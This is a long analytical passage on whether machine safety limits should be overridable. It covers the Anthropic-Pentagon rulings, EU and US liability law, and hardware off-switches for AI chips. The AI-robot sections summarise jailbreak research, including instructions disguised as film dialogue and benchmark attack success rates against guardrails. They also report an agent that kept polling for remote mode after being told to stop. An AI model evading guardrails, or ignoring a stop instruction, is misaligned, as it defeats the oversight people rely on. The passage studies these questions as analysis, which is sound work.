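| Judges | Lin | Katsas and Rao; Henderson dissenting |
| Law | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the risk require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract term |
| Was notice required beforehand? | Yes | No, notice afterwards was enough |
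| Result | Designation and wider bans struck down | Exclusion from Pentagon work stands |

Both courts can be right about the statutes, which are worded differently, but their accounts of the government's motive are harder to reconcile. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Anthropic had made its views public. Katsas took this as a sign that the speech had not provoked the exclusion. Lin thought it showed that officials could accept the contract terms and were punishing Anthropic for the publicity. Her case also covered much broader measures, including the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, which are harder to explain as a precaution against faulty software.

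Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when the record of Congress's debates pointed to a narrower meaning. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance. There was no public sign of a decision by early December.

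### What the rulings mean for safety limits

The cases were about whether the government could exclude Anthropic as a supplier and whether it had punished the company for speaking. Neither court ordered Anthropic to remove a restriction or decided whether a government may force a supplier to do so. The limits at issue were use restrictions, set partly in a contract and partly in the model's training. The D.C. Circuit is therefore not authority for making a company disable an interlock, nor is Lin authority for a company's right to install one that no court can override.

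Even so, Katsas's reading could apply to some safety limits. Section 4713 covers information technology, which may include the software inside other equipment. If a supplier's motive is irrelevant, a battery company that programs its controller to refuse a restart at 63 °C is also deliberately restricting what its product will do. The National Law Review's article on the ruling draws a similar conclusion about ordinary commercial features, such as a software company's ability to cut off a customer who doesn't pay. The secretary would still have to find that there is a significant risk to national security and that no milder remedy is reasonable. But the majority accepted a "clean break" with Claude instead of a review of each system that used it, so the second condition may be fairly easy to meet.

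A published temperature threshold would at least avoid the majority's main concern. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". An army can test a battery at 59 and 61 °C and plan around the result, but it can't test a language model's response to every request a soldier might make. A supplier who wants to sell a government equipment with fixed limits should therefore agree on those limits with the buyer before the sale and let the buyer's engineers try to trigger them.

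### Should private code outrank the law?

Critics of Anthropic often frame the objection as one about command. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses. A broader objection appeals to the rule of law. Legislators debate statutes in public, voters can replace the legislators, and judges can strike a statute down. A limit in a controller's firmware has none of these checks, and two engineers may have chosen it in an afternoon. If the machine then ignores a court, a private company has in effect made a rule that no public body can suspend, and that a patient who dies because of it never had a chance to contest.

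This is a serious objection to limits that companies set for themselves, but it applies to some of Anthropic's restrictions more than others. A contract can't override the law, because it has force only if courts enforce it. A seller who declines to supply a product on certain terms isn't overruling anyone either, unless a law requires the sale. The objection applies more strongly to refusals trained into a model, because they continue after delivery, and a judge who ruled a particular use lawful could not stop the installed model from refusing. Law-following AI would avoid part of the problem because it is meant to defer to the law, but someone would still have to program its understanding of the law.

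The usual reply to the objection that safety limits place private code above the law is that a legislature can enact the limit itself. The EU, for example, requires heavy lorries to have speed limiters that hold them to about 90 kilometres per hour. Neither a driver who is late with urgent medicine nor a transport minister who phones him can lift the limit. Nobody says this places private code above the law, because the limiter enforces a public decision. An official who wants it lifted is asking for an exception that the legislature chose not to make.

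The reply works for speed limiters because the legislature chose the number. Far more often, a statute requires a machine to be safe and leaves the manufacturer or a standards committee to decide what temperature or distance is safe. The limit then has some public authority behind it, but legislators haven't voted on the specific figure, such as 60 °C. A regulator could partly fix this by approving the threshold after hearing from those it affects, including hospitals.

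One of the better arguments for fixed limits is that a battery will still disconnect at 60 °C after an authoritarian government has changed the law. But someone who values the limit because a bad legislature can't remove it can't also claim that its authority comes from legislation, since a limit with that authority should change when the legislature changes its mind. A constitution offers a partial solution because it is law that an ordinary majority can't quickly change, though few people would want to amend one to set a battery's temperature limit.

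For most physical limits, then, the objection is a good reason to have a public body adopt them but a weak reason to let an official lift them during an emergency. The objection is much stronger against use restrictions. Legislatures exist to decide questions such as whether an army should use autonomous weapons or a government should conduct mass surveillance. Congress could have enacted Anthropic's two restrictions or prohibited suppliers from imposing them. It had done neither, so the company and a government department were left to settle the matter by contract.

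### The right to override in the EU's AI Act

European law seems at first to take the opposite approach to Liu's clause. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in certain products. Once the rules for these systems apply, providers will have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to decide not to use the system, "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

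Most of this is compatible with a limit that no one can lift. A recruiter who rejects the software's ranking of applicants overrides an output without lifting any safety limit. The stop button lets people halt a machine, and Liu's rules never prevent that. If a separate thermal switch disconnects the battery, the AI Act gives no one a right to bypass it, because the switch isn't an AI system and its action isn't an AI system's output.

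The conflict arises when the safety limit is itself an AI system. Suppose a kitchen robot stops pouring because a trained model detects a hand beneath the kettle. If the model counts as a high-risk safety component, its detection is an output that an overseer should be able to disregard. Read literally, Article 14 would let the overseer make the robot pour boiling water while the model still detects a hand. But the article's stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A regulator could reasonably conclude that such an override is not "appropriate and proportionate", and that it is enough for the overseer to be able to switch the robot off and pour the water by hand.

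The opposite reading also has some merit. Trained models make mistakes that a thermal switch doesn't, and the EU's lawmakers wanted people to be able to correct them. If the model keeps mistaking a wooden spoon for a hand, a cook who can see the spoon has better information than the robot. A manufacturer could address both concerns by letting the cook dismiss the model's warning and adding a simpler device, such as a sensor for skin contact or body heat near the spout, that still blocks the pour when it detects a hand.

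## Who answers for the harm when no one could lift the limit?

Suppose the hot battery has no override. It stays off, the hospital's reserve power runs out, and two patients die. At the inquiry, the governor says she ordered a restart, and the operator says he pressed the button but nothing happened. The engineer who set the limit at 60 °C says it followed an industry standard, and the committee that wrote the standard says it had never heard of this hospital. All of them may be telling the truth. Critics can therefore object that a non-override clause lets people die without anyone having to answer for it.

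Answering for a death can mean explaining it, taking the blame or paying compensation, and one person need not do all three. A manufacturer may owe the families money for an honest mistake. The governor may have to explain a disaster to voters even though she could not have prevented it. A limit that nobody can lift mainly affects blame, because it is unfair to blame people for failing to do the impossible.

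### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have worried about this problem mostly for machines that learn. Andreas Matthias described it in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People traditionally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. But if the machine learns, Matthias argued, neither of them can predict its behaviour, so neither can fairly be blamed. He thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes his argument as the claim that the less people can control a machine's behaviour or intervene in it, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible.

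Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who should answer when an autonomous weapon does something that would normally be a war crime. The designers built it to make its own choices, so he thought it unfair to blame them for a particular choice. The commanding officer could not control the choice either, so command responsibility fits badly. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

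A battery that disconnects at 60 °C is a poor example of this gap. Someone set that limit in writing, and an engineer can test exactly what the controller does above and below it, so the maker can't claim to be surprised by its behaviour. The maker may not have known about this hospital, but anyone who sells a grid battery should expect some lives to depend on the electricity, just as bridge designers have to consider users they will never meet.

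The gap reopens if the limit relies on a trained model. If the kitchen robot mistakes a spoon for a hand, nobody chose that mistake, and the developer may be unable to explain it. Combining such a limit with a non-override clause is probably worst for accountability, because nobody could predict when the limit would trip or do anything about it.

Even for machines that learn, philosophers disagree about the responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create one, and that a gap need not be a problem. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest filling it with a "blank check", in which a sufficiently senior person agrees in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even without any other causal link to its actions.

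Liu's design in the LERA paper requires a judgment before a machine acts, although she leaves open who should make it. She says this stops responsibility from being "diluted, transferred, or implicitly absorbed" by automated systems. But a machine that stays off needs no judgment, so nobody has accepted responsibility if patients die because the battery did nothing. To fill this gap, a named official could sign for the 60 °C limit before anyone installs the battery, and agree to answer for harm from trips as well as from restarts. The signature would mean little, however, if the official never faced any consequences.

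### The moral crumple zone

People may also blame the wrong person. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure he or she barely controlled. Elish compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation rather than a person.

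One of her cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators believed there was too much water because their instruments were misleading. They shut off pumps that had started automatically, and more than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A journalist later said the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone.

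Designers and managers also contributed to the accident, so that remark is a weaker argument for banning overrides than it sounds. The designers had given the operators no direct reading of the water level, which they needed, and managers had kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage began the accident. Blaming only the operators would have left both problems in place.

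In a more recent case, the operator took the blame after a company had bypassed a safety limit. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving and relied on a safety driver to brake instead. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that he might seek charges against the driver. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company. The driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She was partly to blame, but people are bad at monitoring a system that almost never requires them to step in.

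Elish writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and a few famous accidents can't show how common the pattern is. She offers the Therac-25 as a counterexample, since press reports and lawsuits blamed the machine and its maker. She thinks this was partly because the overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

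A ban on overrides can protect an operator from becoming a crumple zone. If everyone knows that the battery's restart button does nothing after a trip, nobody can claim that he should have used it to save the hospital. An override that comes with an hour's warning and a confusing display may give him just enough control to be blamed. Liu's emergency protocol could also expose the governor to blame, since her name would go on the record even if a bad sensor had misled her.

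People sometimes want to keep an override because they think a human must remain accountable. Military targeting gives a reason to doubt this argument. In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) report that people in the American and Israeli forces formally approve or veto every target an AI system recommends. But the pace of the work, the opacity of the software and people's tendency to trust it leave them little time or reason to object. A person in that position can approve a target without really making the decision.

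### What a log can and can't settle

Supporters of fixed limits can reply that a ban on overrides makes responsibility clearer. When people may override a limit, investigators have to work out who contacted whom and what each person knew. With a fixed limit, the main decision is the choice of threshold, and the design records should show who made it and why. The controller logs each trip. If the maker also publishes the limit, the hospital knows that the battery may disconnect on a hot day and becomes responsible for having a working generator.

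Suppose the battery's log contains these entries:

- 14:02: cell 9 at 63 °C, discharge stopped;
- 14:20: operator's restart command rejected;
- 14:55: operator's restart command rejected.

This supports the operator's story, and a hospital technician can compare it with the time the ward lost power. But the log records only the thermometer's readings, so if the thermometer was faulty, the logged temperature is wrong. No one can tell from the log whether 60 °C was a reasonable limit, whether the hospital should have tested its generator, or who should compensate the families.

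Those questions depend on the designers' reasons, and even exact records may show only that the reasons were poor, as with AECL's risk estimates for the Therac-25. Investigators may also trace a decision to a company but not to a person. US prosecutors charged only one individual over the 737 MAX, a former Boeing technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

The rule on overrides changes who has to answer for the battery:

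| Rule | Someone restarts the battery and it burns | The battery stays off and patients die |
|---|---|---|
| Free override | The operator and whoever gave the order, though each may blame the other | Everyone who could have restarted it |
| Override with a signed record | The governor, by name | The governor, for not signing |
| No override | Nobody could restart it; if the limit failed, the maker | Whoever chose or approved 60 °C |

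Under all three rules, the hospital has to answer for its generator and the maker for a faulty sensor.

When overrides are unrestricted, investigators have the most people to question and the least evidence. A signed record solves that problem for restarts but may miss decisions not to act. If the governor restarts the battery, her name goes in the log, but if she ignores the hospital's call, there may be no entry. A cautious politician could conclude that doing nothing is safer for her career, even when it is worse for the patients. Recording every override request, including those nobody approved, would reduce that temptation.

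Banning overrides moves responsibility to people who made their decisions years earlier and were nowhere near the hospital. Whether a court or regulator can still hold them accountable depends a good deal on product liability law.

### Product liability in the EU

The EU has replaced its 1985 rules on defective products. The new directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). The old rules continue to cover a battery sold before then.

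The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. It treats software, including firmware and AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that arise after the sale from software under their control, such as an update that sets a battery's limit too low.

The families would first have to show that the battery was defective when it stopped. The directive defines a defect by the safety people are entitled to expect, not by fitness for use. A grid battery that disconnects when a cell overheats may only be temporarily unfit for use, which does not by itself make it defective. But if a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, a court must consider whether it failed to do so. A battery sold to the hospital as emergency power is therefore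 more likely to count as defective than the same battery sold to the grid.

Following a standard would seldom protect the engineer's company from liability. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that complying with legal requirements caused the defect, but WRS isn't law, and neither are many industry standards. If a legislature enacted a non-override clause, however, a manufacturer could argue that the law had caused the defect. The directive would not make the legislature pay instead, although it allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims who can't recover damages from anyone.

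Other provisions make it harder for a manufacturer to shift the blame onto an operator. If a defect and an operator's mistake together injure a patient, the manufacturer's liability to the patient stays the same. The manufacturer cannot limit that liability by contract, and a warning label does not make an unsafe design safe. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes by a machine operator who loses concentration.

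The directive also lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and design records, in an understandable form once claimants have shown that their claim is plausible. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The same presumption applies if the product lacks a logging function that the law requires.

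The directive covers deaths, injuries and damage to private property, but not purely financial losses or damage to property used only for business. The families could claim, but the hospital couldn't recover the cost of a ruined scanner. Claims also normally expire ten years after the product is placed on the market. A grid battery can last longer than that, so its limit could still be in force after the maker's liability has ended.

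### Product liability in the United States

US product liability is mostly state law, and no leading case seems to decide whether a safety limit that nobody can override makes a machine defective. In many states, the families would have to propose a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk, such as a battery with an override key. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law from the American Law Institute, a design that would have saved these patients is still not a reasonable alternative if it introduces equal or greater dangers. The maker would reply that people would use the key at other times to restart batteries that then caught fire. A jury would have to compare the two risks, probably without good data on either.

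The best-known American lawsuits over a missing override concerned the brake override, which slows a car by cutting engine power when the driver presses the brake. After reports of Toyota cars speeding out of control, plaintiffs argued that the cars should have had one. In 2013 a Los Angeles jury found that a 2006 Camry without one was not defective.

If the patients' families sued the power company, they might lose because the patients weren't its customers. During New York's 1977 blackout, a tenant fell on the dark stairs of his building and sued the electricity company, Con Edison. The state's highest court ruled in *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985) that Con Edison, though grossly negligent, owed him no duty because the landlord was the customer for the electricity on the stairs. The judges wanted to avoid exposing the company to claims from millions of people.

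In most US courts, following a safety regulation is evidence that a design was sound but not a complete defence. Military equipment is a large exception. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine helicopter co-pilot argued that his son had drowned after a crash because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the water pressure. The Supreme Court held that a contractor isn't liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. Service members generally can't sue the government for such injuries either. If the Army specified a limit that nobody could lift, and that limit trapped a crew in a burning vehicle, their families might have nobody to sue.

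### Voters, engineers and public rules

Compensation does not resolve the complaint that a ban on overrides moves a decision about people's lives from an elected governor to an unelected engineer. If the governor handles the emergency badly, voters can remove her at the next election. They can't remove an engineer at a battery company or a member of a standards committee, and few voters could name one.

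Elections, however, are a weak check on a decision made in one afternoon. People also vote on taxes and schools, the residents next to the battery are a tiny share of the electorate, and the governor may not be running again. Engineers can lose their jobs, and in some cases a licensing board can stop them from practising. Like elections, these penalties come after the harm, and they give the public no say in choosing the limit.

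Public rule-making can give people that say. A regulator publishes a proposed limit, invites comments and explains its final choice, which opponents can challenge in court. Environmental groups and fuel sellers used this process to object to EPA's diesel proposal. Voters also have indirect power over EPA's engineers, because they can vote out the president whose appointees run the agency.

On the power grid, industry can write a rule and a public body then decides whether to adopt it. FERC's *Version One Regional Reliability Standard for Transmission Operations* (2011) records the federal energy regulator's approval of a standard on operating limits in the western states, which the region's own coordinating council had developed. The regulator's commissioners are not elected, but the president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. The standard gave operators at most 30 minutes to bring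 the flow on a major transmission path back under its limit. The commissioners approved that deadline, while engineers still worked out the limit for each path. A regulator could likewise approve the method for choosing a battery's temperature limit and leave the figure for each model to its maker.

This kind of accountability requires that people know about the rule while they can still influence it. Battery companies can send experts to every consultation, but a hospital may not realise that a battery standard affects its patients. Even reading the rule can be difficult, because standards bodies often charge for copies. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the European Commission should have given two non-profit groups access to toy-safety standards that formed part of EU law.

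Writing a limit into law can also make it harder for victims to get compensation. If a legislature made the 60 °C limit compulsory and banned overrides, voters would know whom to blame for a bad rule. But under the EU directive, the manufacturer could argue that it had only obeyed the law, and the patients' families might receive nothing. The legislature could avoid this by requiring the government, in the same law, to compensate people harmed by the limit.

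## Who may change a limit, and what lies between a ban and free override?

Suppose the maker of the hot battery adopts the non-override clause in full. One cell is at 63 °C, the battery has tripped, and neither the governor nor a judge can restart it. The maker's software team can still send an update that raises the limit from 60 to 65 °C. The battery then passes its temperature check, and the operator can restart it. Liu forbids people to justify a restart this way, but that written rule doesn't prevent the update from installing.

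A ban on overrides takes authority from the people who give orders and leaves it with whoever can alter the threshold, update the software or replace the part. A governor who understands this will call the maker instead of the operator. The ban's effect therefore depends on how quickly the maker could change the limit and how many people would have to help.

Some thresholds go out of date, so it would not be sensible to make them all permanent. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a cap on the number of calculations used to train an AI model, as a rough stand-in for how dangerous it might be. As training methods improve, developers need fewer calculations to reach the same ability, so a fixed cap lets through more capable models every year. They suggest that a panel of experts revise the cap regularly, and point to the EU's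 AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its threshold without the full approval of Parliament. Battery cells change more slowly, but a 60 °C limit could still prove wrong as cells age or new tests are done.

### Limits trained into an AI model

Developers train the AI models that control robots to refuse dangerous instructions. Such a limit is hard to inspect because it isn't written down anywhere as a number. The developer, or anyone else with a copy of the model and enough computing power, can change it by training the model further, but this takes time and may alter other behaviour.

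People who can't retrain the model may still get past the limit by choosing their words, as researchers did when they disguised instructions to a robot as movie dialogue. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) reports that the robots in those tests rejected openly malicious commands and that the researchers did not touch the hardware. Anyone who can talk to the robot may therefore be able to override a trained limit, and that is a much larger group than any regulator would choose.

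Lindahl (2025) reports similar problems in a study involving Carnegie Mellon University. The study examined robots whose AI models had personal information about people, such as their nationality or religion. Every model approved at least one command that could have caused serious harm. The researchers called for independent safety certification, as in aviation or medicine.

These cases don't show how often a trained limit fails, but *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in simulated homes. The researchers disguised 300 dangerous household instructions with five known kinds of attack. When the robot had no protection beyond the AI model's own training, the harmful outcome happened in 47.7 per cent of cases on average. The training may have been weaker than that figure suggests, because the robot completed only 65 per cent of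 its safe tasks and may have avoided some harm by failing to carry out the instruction. On the other hand, it ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models may resist these attacks better.

Training can still be useful as one protection among several. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) argues for layered safeguards, and Penn Engineering lists safety training as one layer, alongside written rules for the model and checks at several stages. But training alone can't yet support a non-override clause, which is a promise that the limit will hold whatever anyone says to the machine.

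### Limits in separate software

Robotics engineers usually assume that the most sophisticated part of a system will sometimes be wrong. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes how they pair an uncertified high-performance controller with a verified safety controller, which takes over when the robot is at risk of breaking a safety condition.

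Sometimes engineers can prove that a check of this kind works. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, covers reachability analysis, in which software works out the positions a robot could reach by following a plan and rejects the plan if any of them is unsafe. The proof depends on the accuracy of its description of the robot and of the sensor data. It can show that an arm will stay out of a marked zone, but not that someone marked the zone in the right place.

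Checks that have to judge the meaning of an instruction are harder to get right. Wang and colleagues added six protective systems to their virtual robot, one at a time, and all of them reduced the harm. RoboSafe, the strictest, cut it to 5.8 per cent, the lowest of the six, but also blocked 91 per cent of safe instructions, and the robot completed only 11 per cent of its safe tasks. AgentSpec, which applies fixed written rules, blocked just 3.4 per cent of safe instructions but left the most harm, at 35.6 per cent. A version of Llama Guard that read only the text of the instruction scored best overall. It blocked 2.7 per cent of safe instructions and cut the harm to 20.1 per cent.

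If nobody could override RoboSafe, the robot would do almost nothing, and its owner would probably remove the protection. Few owners would object to a ban on overriding AgentSpec, but AgentSpec would protect them much less.

When Llama Guard also received the robot's camera view, the share of attacks that got past it rose from 40 to 54 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that pictures full of ordinary household objects diluted the warning signs in the text. This is a problem for the kitchen robot, which needs its camera to tell a mug from a hand.

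Whoever maintains a separate check can often change it on every machine at once over a network. That makes safety limits easy to weaken as well as to repair.

### The same interlocks for people and an AI agent

A laboratory in China has tried using the same software interlocks for its staff and an AI agent. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how versions of Anthropic's Claude operated a sputtering machine, which deposits very thin layers of material in a vacuum chamber. The agent wrote the recipes for a ruthenium and carbon mirror and started the runs.

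The agent sends its requests to the control software that the human operators already used. The software enforces interlocks on the same path for both, so an interlock that stops an operator at the panel also stops the equivalent request from the agent. The agent also needs a digital key, which comes in three tiers. The lowest tier only lets it inspect the machine, and the higher ones let it run recipes or command devices directly. The laboratory chooses the tier when it issues the key and can set a ceiling for all keys, so the agent can't get a higher tier by arguing for it.

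In one small incident, a machine in local mode, which blocks remote uploads, rejected three of an agent's recipes. The agent had been instructed to stop in that situation, but it kept checking whether remote mode had come back. The instruction didn't stop the agent from checking, but the mode setting, a mechanism in the machine, kept the recipes out until the operator changed it.

The evidence covers only ordinary use. Penkov and colleagues say that nobody tested the safety layer against deliberate attempts to break it, and they do not claim it would resist them. They contrast it with another laboratory's system for controlling trapped ions, where a person must approve sensitive operations. That team ran 1,932 attack scripts against its own filter and found that one stage could be evaded. Penkov also owns the company that sells the sputtering machine's control software, but he and his colleagues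 disclose this and list 16 defects in the software, the AI agent's connections to it and the laboratory's records.

Some of these defects matter for any limit that nobody can lift. When a fault paused the machine, open valves stayed open and gas kept flowing, because nobody had defined a safe state. A ban on overrides would have held the machine in whatever condition it was in. The interlocks also missed errors that nobody had thought to measure. One run finished normally although the operator had forgotten to load anything to coat, and a recipe that passed every check produced layers whose repeating pattern was 20 per cent too thick.

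### Limits in hardware

Hardware is usually the slowest place to change a limit. If the maker wires a heat-sensitive switch set to 60 °C into the battery's main circuit, someone has to visit the battery and replace the switch to change the threshold. An engineer can test the switch by heating it to 61 °C. Neither the governor nor a thief on another continent can get a thousand of these switches altered by tonight, but neither can the maker if 60 °C turns out to be wrong.

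For robots, Barez wants protection that works even when the AI is wrong, including a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter. The brake is well suited to hardware, but the zones are harder to build that way because people move. A sensor and software must track them, and whoever can update that software can move the zones.

### Off-switches in AI chips

Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips. Some researchers want to build these chips so that they stop working unless an authority keeps renewing its approval, which would help governments enforce export rules or a treaty on dangerous AI. Because the chips would respond to a lapse in approval rather than a measured danger, this limit is more like the coded lock on a nuclear weapon than the battery's thermometer. It raises the question of who can change a limit on a much larger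 scale, since governments would be competing for control over the approval.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that the switch has to work by withholding a licence, because a chip's owner could block a "stop" message. A chip that needs an unexpired licence stops by itself when no new one arrives, just as the brake on a press grips when the power fails. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari estimates that each block takes about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would then use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent, of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

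Both proposals allow for several governments to share control, but this can mean opposite things. Suppose there are three governments, and G is true for each one that has signed a current licence. The designers could choose either of these rules:

Chip runs ⟺ G₁ ∨ G₂ ∨ G₃

Chip runs ⟺ G₁ ∧ G₂ ∧ G₃

An "or" rule keeps the chip running on one signature, so all three governments must withhold approval to switch it off, whereas an "and" rule lets any one of them switch it off alone. A country that depends on imported chips would much prefer the first rule, while one worried about what others might build could prefer the second. Requiring two signatures out of three is a compromise, but it lets any two governments act against the third.

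Governments would also have to decide who may change the rules inside the chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a processor that would accept only updates approved by chosen parties. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that a few major states or blocs should all have to sign each update. This would protect each of them from the others, but a new restriction would pass only if the government least worried about the risk agreed. Each update would expire after, say, three months, so that nobody could keep running old rules. If the governments couldn't agree on a new update, a majority could extend the current one.

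Without the extension, one government could refuse to sign anything and let every chip lock until it got its way. But if one signature were enough for an extension, a government could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Requiring unanimous consent protects the rules from one reckless government, but Aarne and Petrie also worry that a government might find a way to defeat the restrictions on its own chips and then veto any change to the rules, leaving everyone else bound.

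Switching off chips could also harm people who rely on them. As a safeguard, Aarne and Petrie suggest a baseline that would always permit small computations, though they expect this to be technically very difficult at first.

Ansari finds that chip off-switches still need research and development, and rates joint control by several parties as speculative because nobody has built a prototype. It is still unclear what should happen when a government doesn't respond. Development could take 18 months to four years, and getting enough of the new chips into use could take another four years. Ansari also expects many states to reject a switch that gives someone else so much leverage over them.

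Nvidia objects to built-in kill switches, calling one "a permanent flaw beyond user control" in a statement quoted by Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, Nvidia's security chief compared the idea to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip promoted by the US government in the 1990s that had a built-in way for officials to read messages. Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* notes that a researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in that built-in access in 1994. Nvidia has a commercial interest in avoiding controls on its chips, but the precedent is still a fair warning. An attacker could steal a key that lets a government switch off chips.

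The Chip Security Act, a much more modest bill before the US Congress, would make companies verify that advanced chips stay in authorised locations. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a passage saying that it doesn't require a kill switch. Nvidia and the Chinese government nevertheless oppose measures such as location checks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that the bill was due to go into the Senate's annual defence bill.

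### Five arrangements between a ban and free override

Two-person approval is the simplest change to an ordinary override. Liu's emergency protocol needs only one person's credential, so requiring a second would protect against both a reckless governor and a thief with her password. The benefit depends on how often the trips are real. In the earlier cost model, an official overrode 10 per cent of real trips and 80 per cent of false ones. If two such officials judge independently and both must agree, the rates become:

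0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of real trips

0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of false trips

The second official lowers the expected cost from 58.8 to 56.5 where stopping is expensive and nine trips in ten are real. Where half the trips are false, the cost rises from 38 to 41, because the second official blocks more good restarts than bad ones. The calculation also assumes that the two officials make mistakes independently, but two people who read the same broken display, or who both owe their jobs to the governor, will often make the same mistake.

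A waiting period gives people time to check an order and to change their minds. The hospital has an hour of reserve power, so a 24-hour wait would amount to a ban. Ten minutes would be enough for the operator to phone the governor's office and ask whether the order was real. Waiting does much less harm when someone wants to change the threshold. If every update that raised the battery's limit took effect a week after the maker announced it, the fire service could object in time, and nobody could use an update to disguise an override. The maker would still need a faster route for urgent repairs, and people would be tempted to use it for updates that aren't urgent.

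A signed public record can deter people who expect to answer for what they sign, but it doesn't block anything, and it does little against a forger, who would leave someone else's name. A record of software changes is more reliable if the machine produces it. Aarne and Petrie discuss chips that report which version of the rules they are running, so outsiders don't have to rely on the owner's word. The chips would also have to prevent a return to older versions, or an owner could report the new rules and then restore the old ones. Armed forces can't publish every override during a war, but they could show the record to a legislative committee or release it later.

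Another option is to let people override only some limits, as the battle short switch does. The battery might have one limit at 50 °C to make its cells last longer and another at 60 °C to prevent fires, and the governor could override only the first. The sputtering laboratory already divides its limits this way. Its interlocks are in the control software, but the rule that a person must authorise a new pair of materials exists only as project policy, so staff could waive it without changing the machine. Drawing up the list is the hard part, because the designers have to predict which limits people will need to override, and they might be wrong, as the people who wrote nuclear licences were before Three Mile Island.

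The power to override could also go to a body outside the chain of command. For the battery, this might be a duty officer at the fire service, who knows about fires and doesn't work for the governor. An outsider can refuse without risking their career, but may know little about the machine or be hard to reach, which is partly why the NRC declined to give its own staff such a role. The designers would need to decide what happens if the duty officer doesn't answer within 15 minutes. If the battery stays off, people at the hospital could die because a phone line is down. If the governor can then decide alone, she has a reason to call when she expects no answer.

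Designers can combine these arrangements, as process plants already do for planned bypasses.

### Stopping quickly and recovering slowly

A machine can also regain permission to act without an override when its readings improve, and in war an enemy may be able to influence those readings. Oktenli, who had earlier proposed building a commander's authorisation into weapons, offers a rule for this in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute: "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately."

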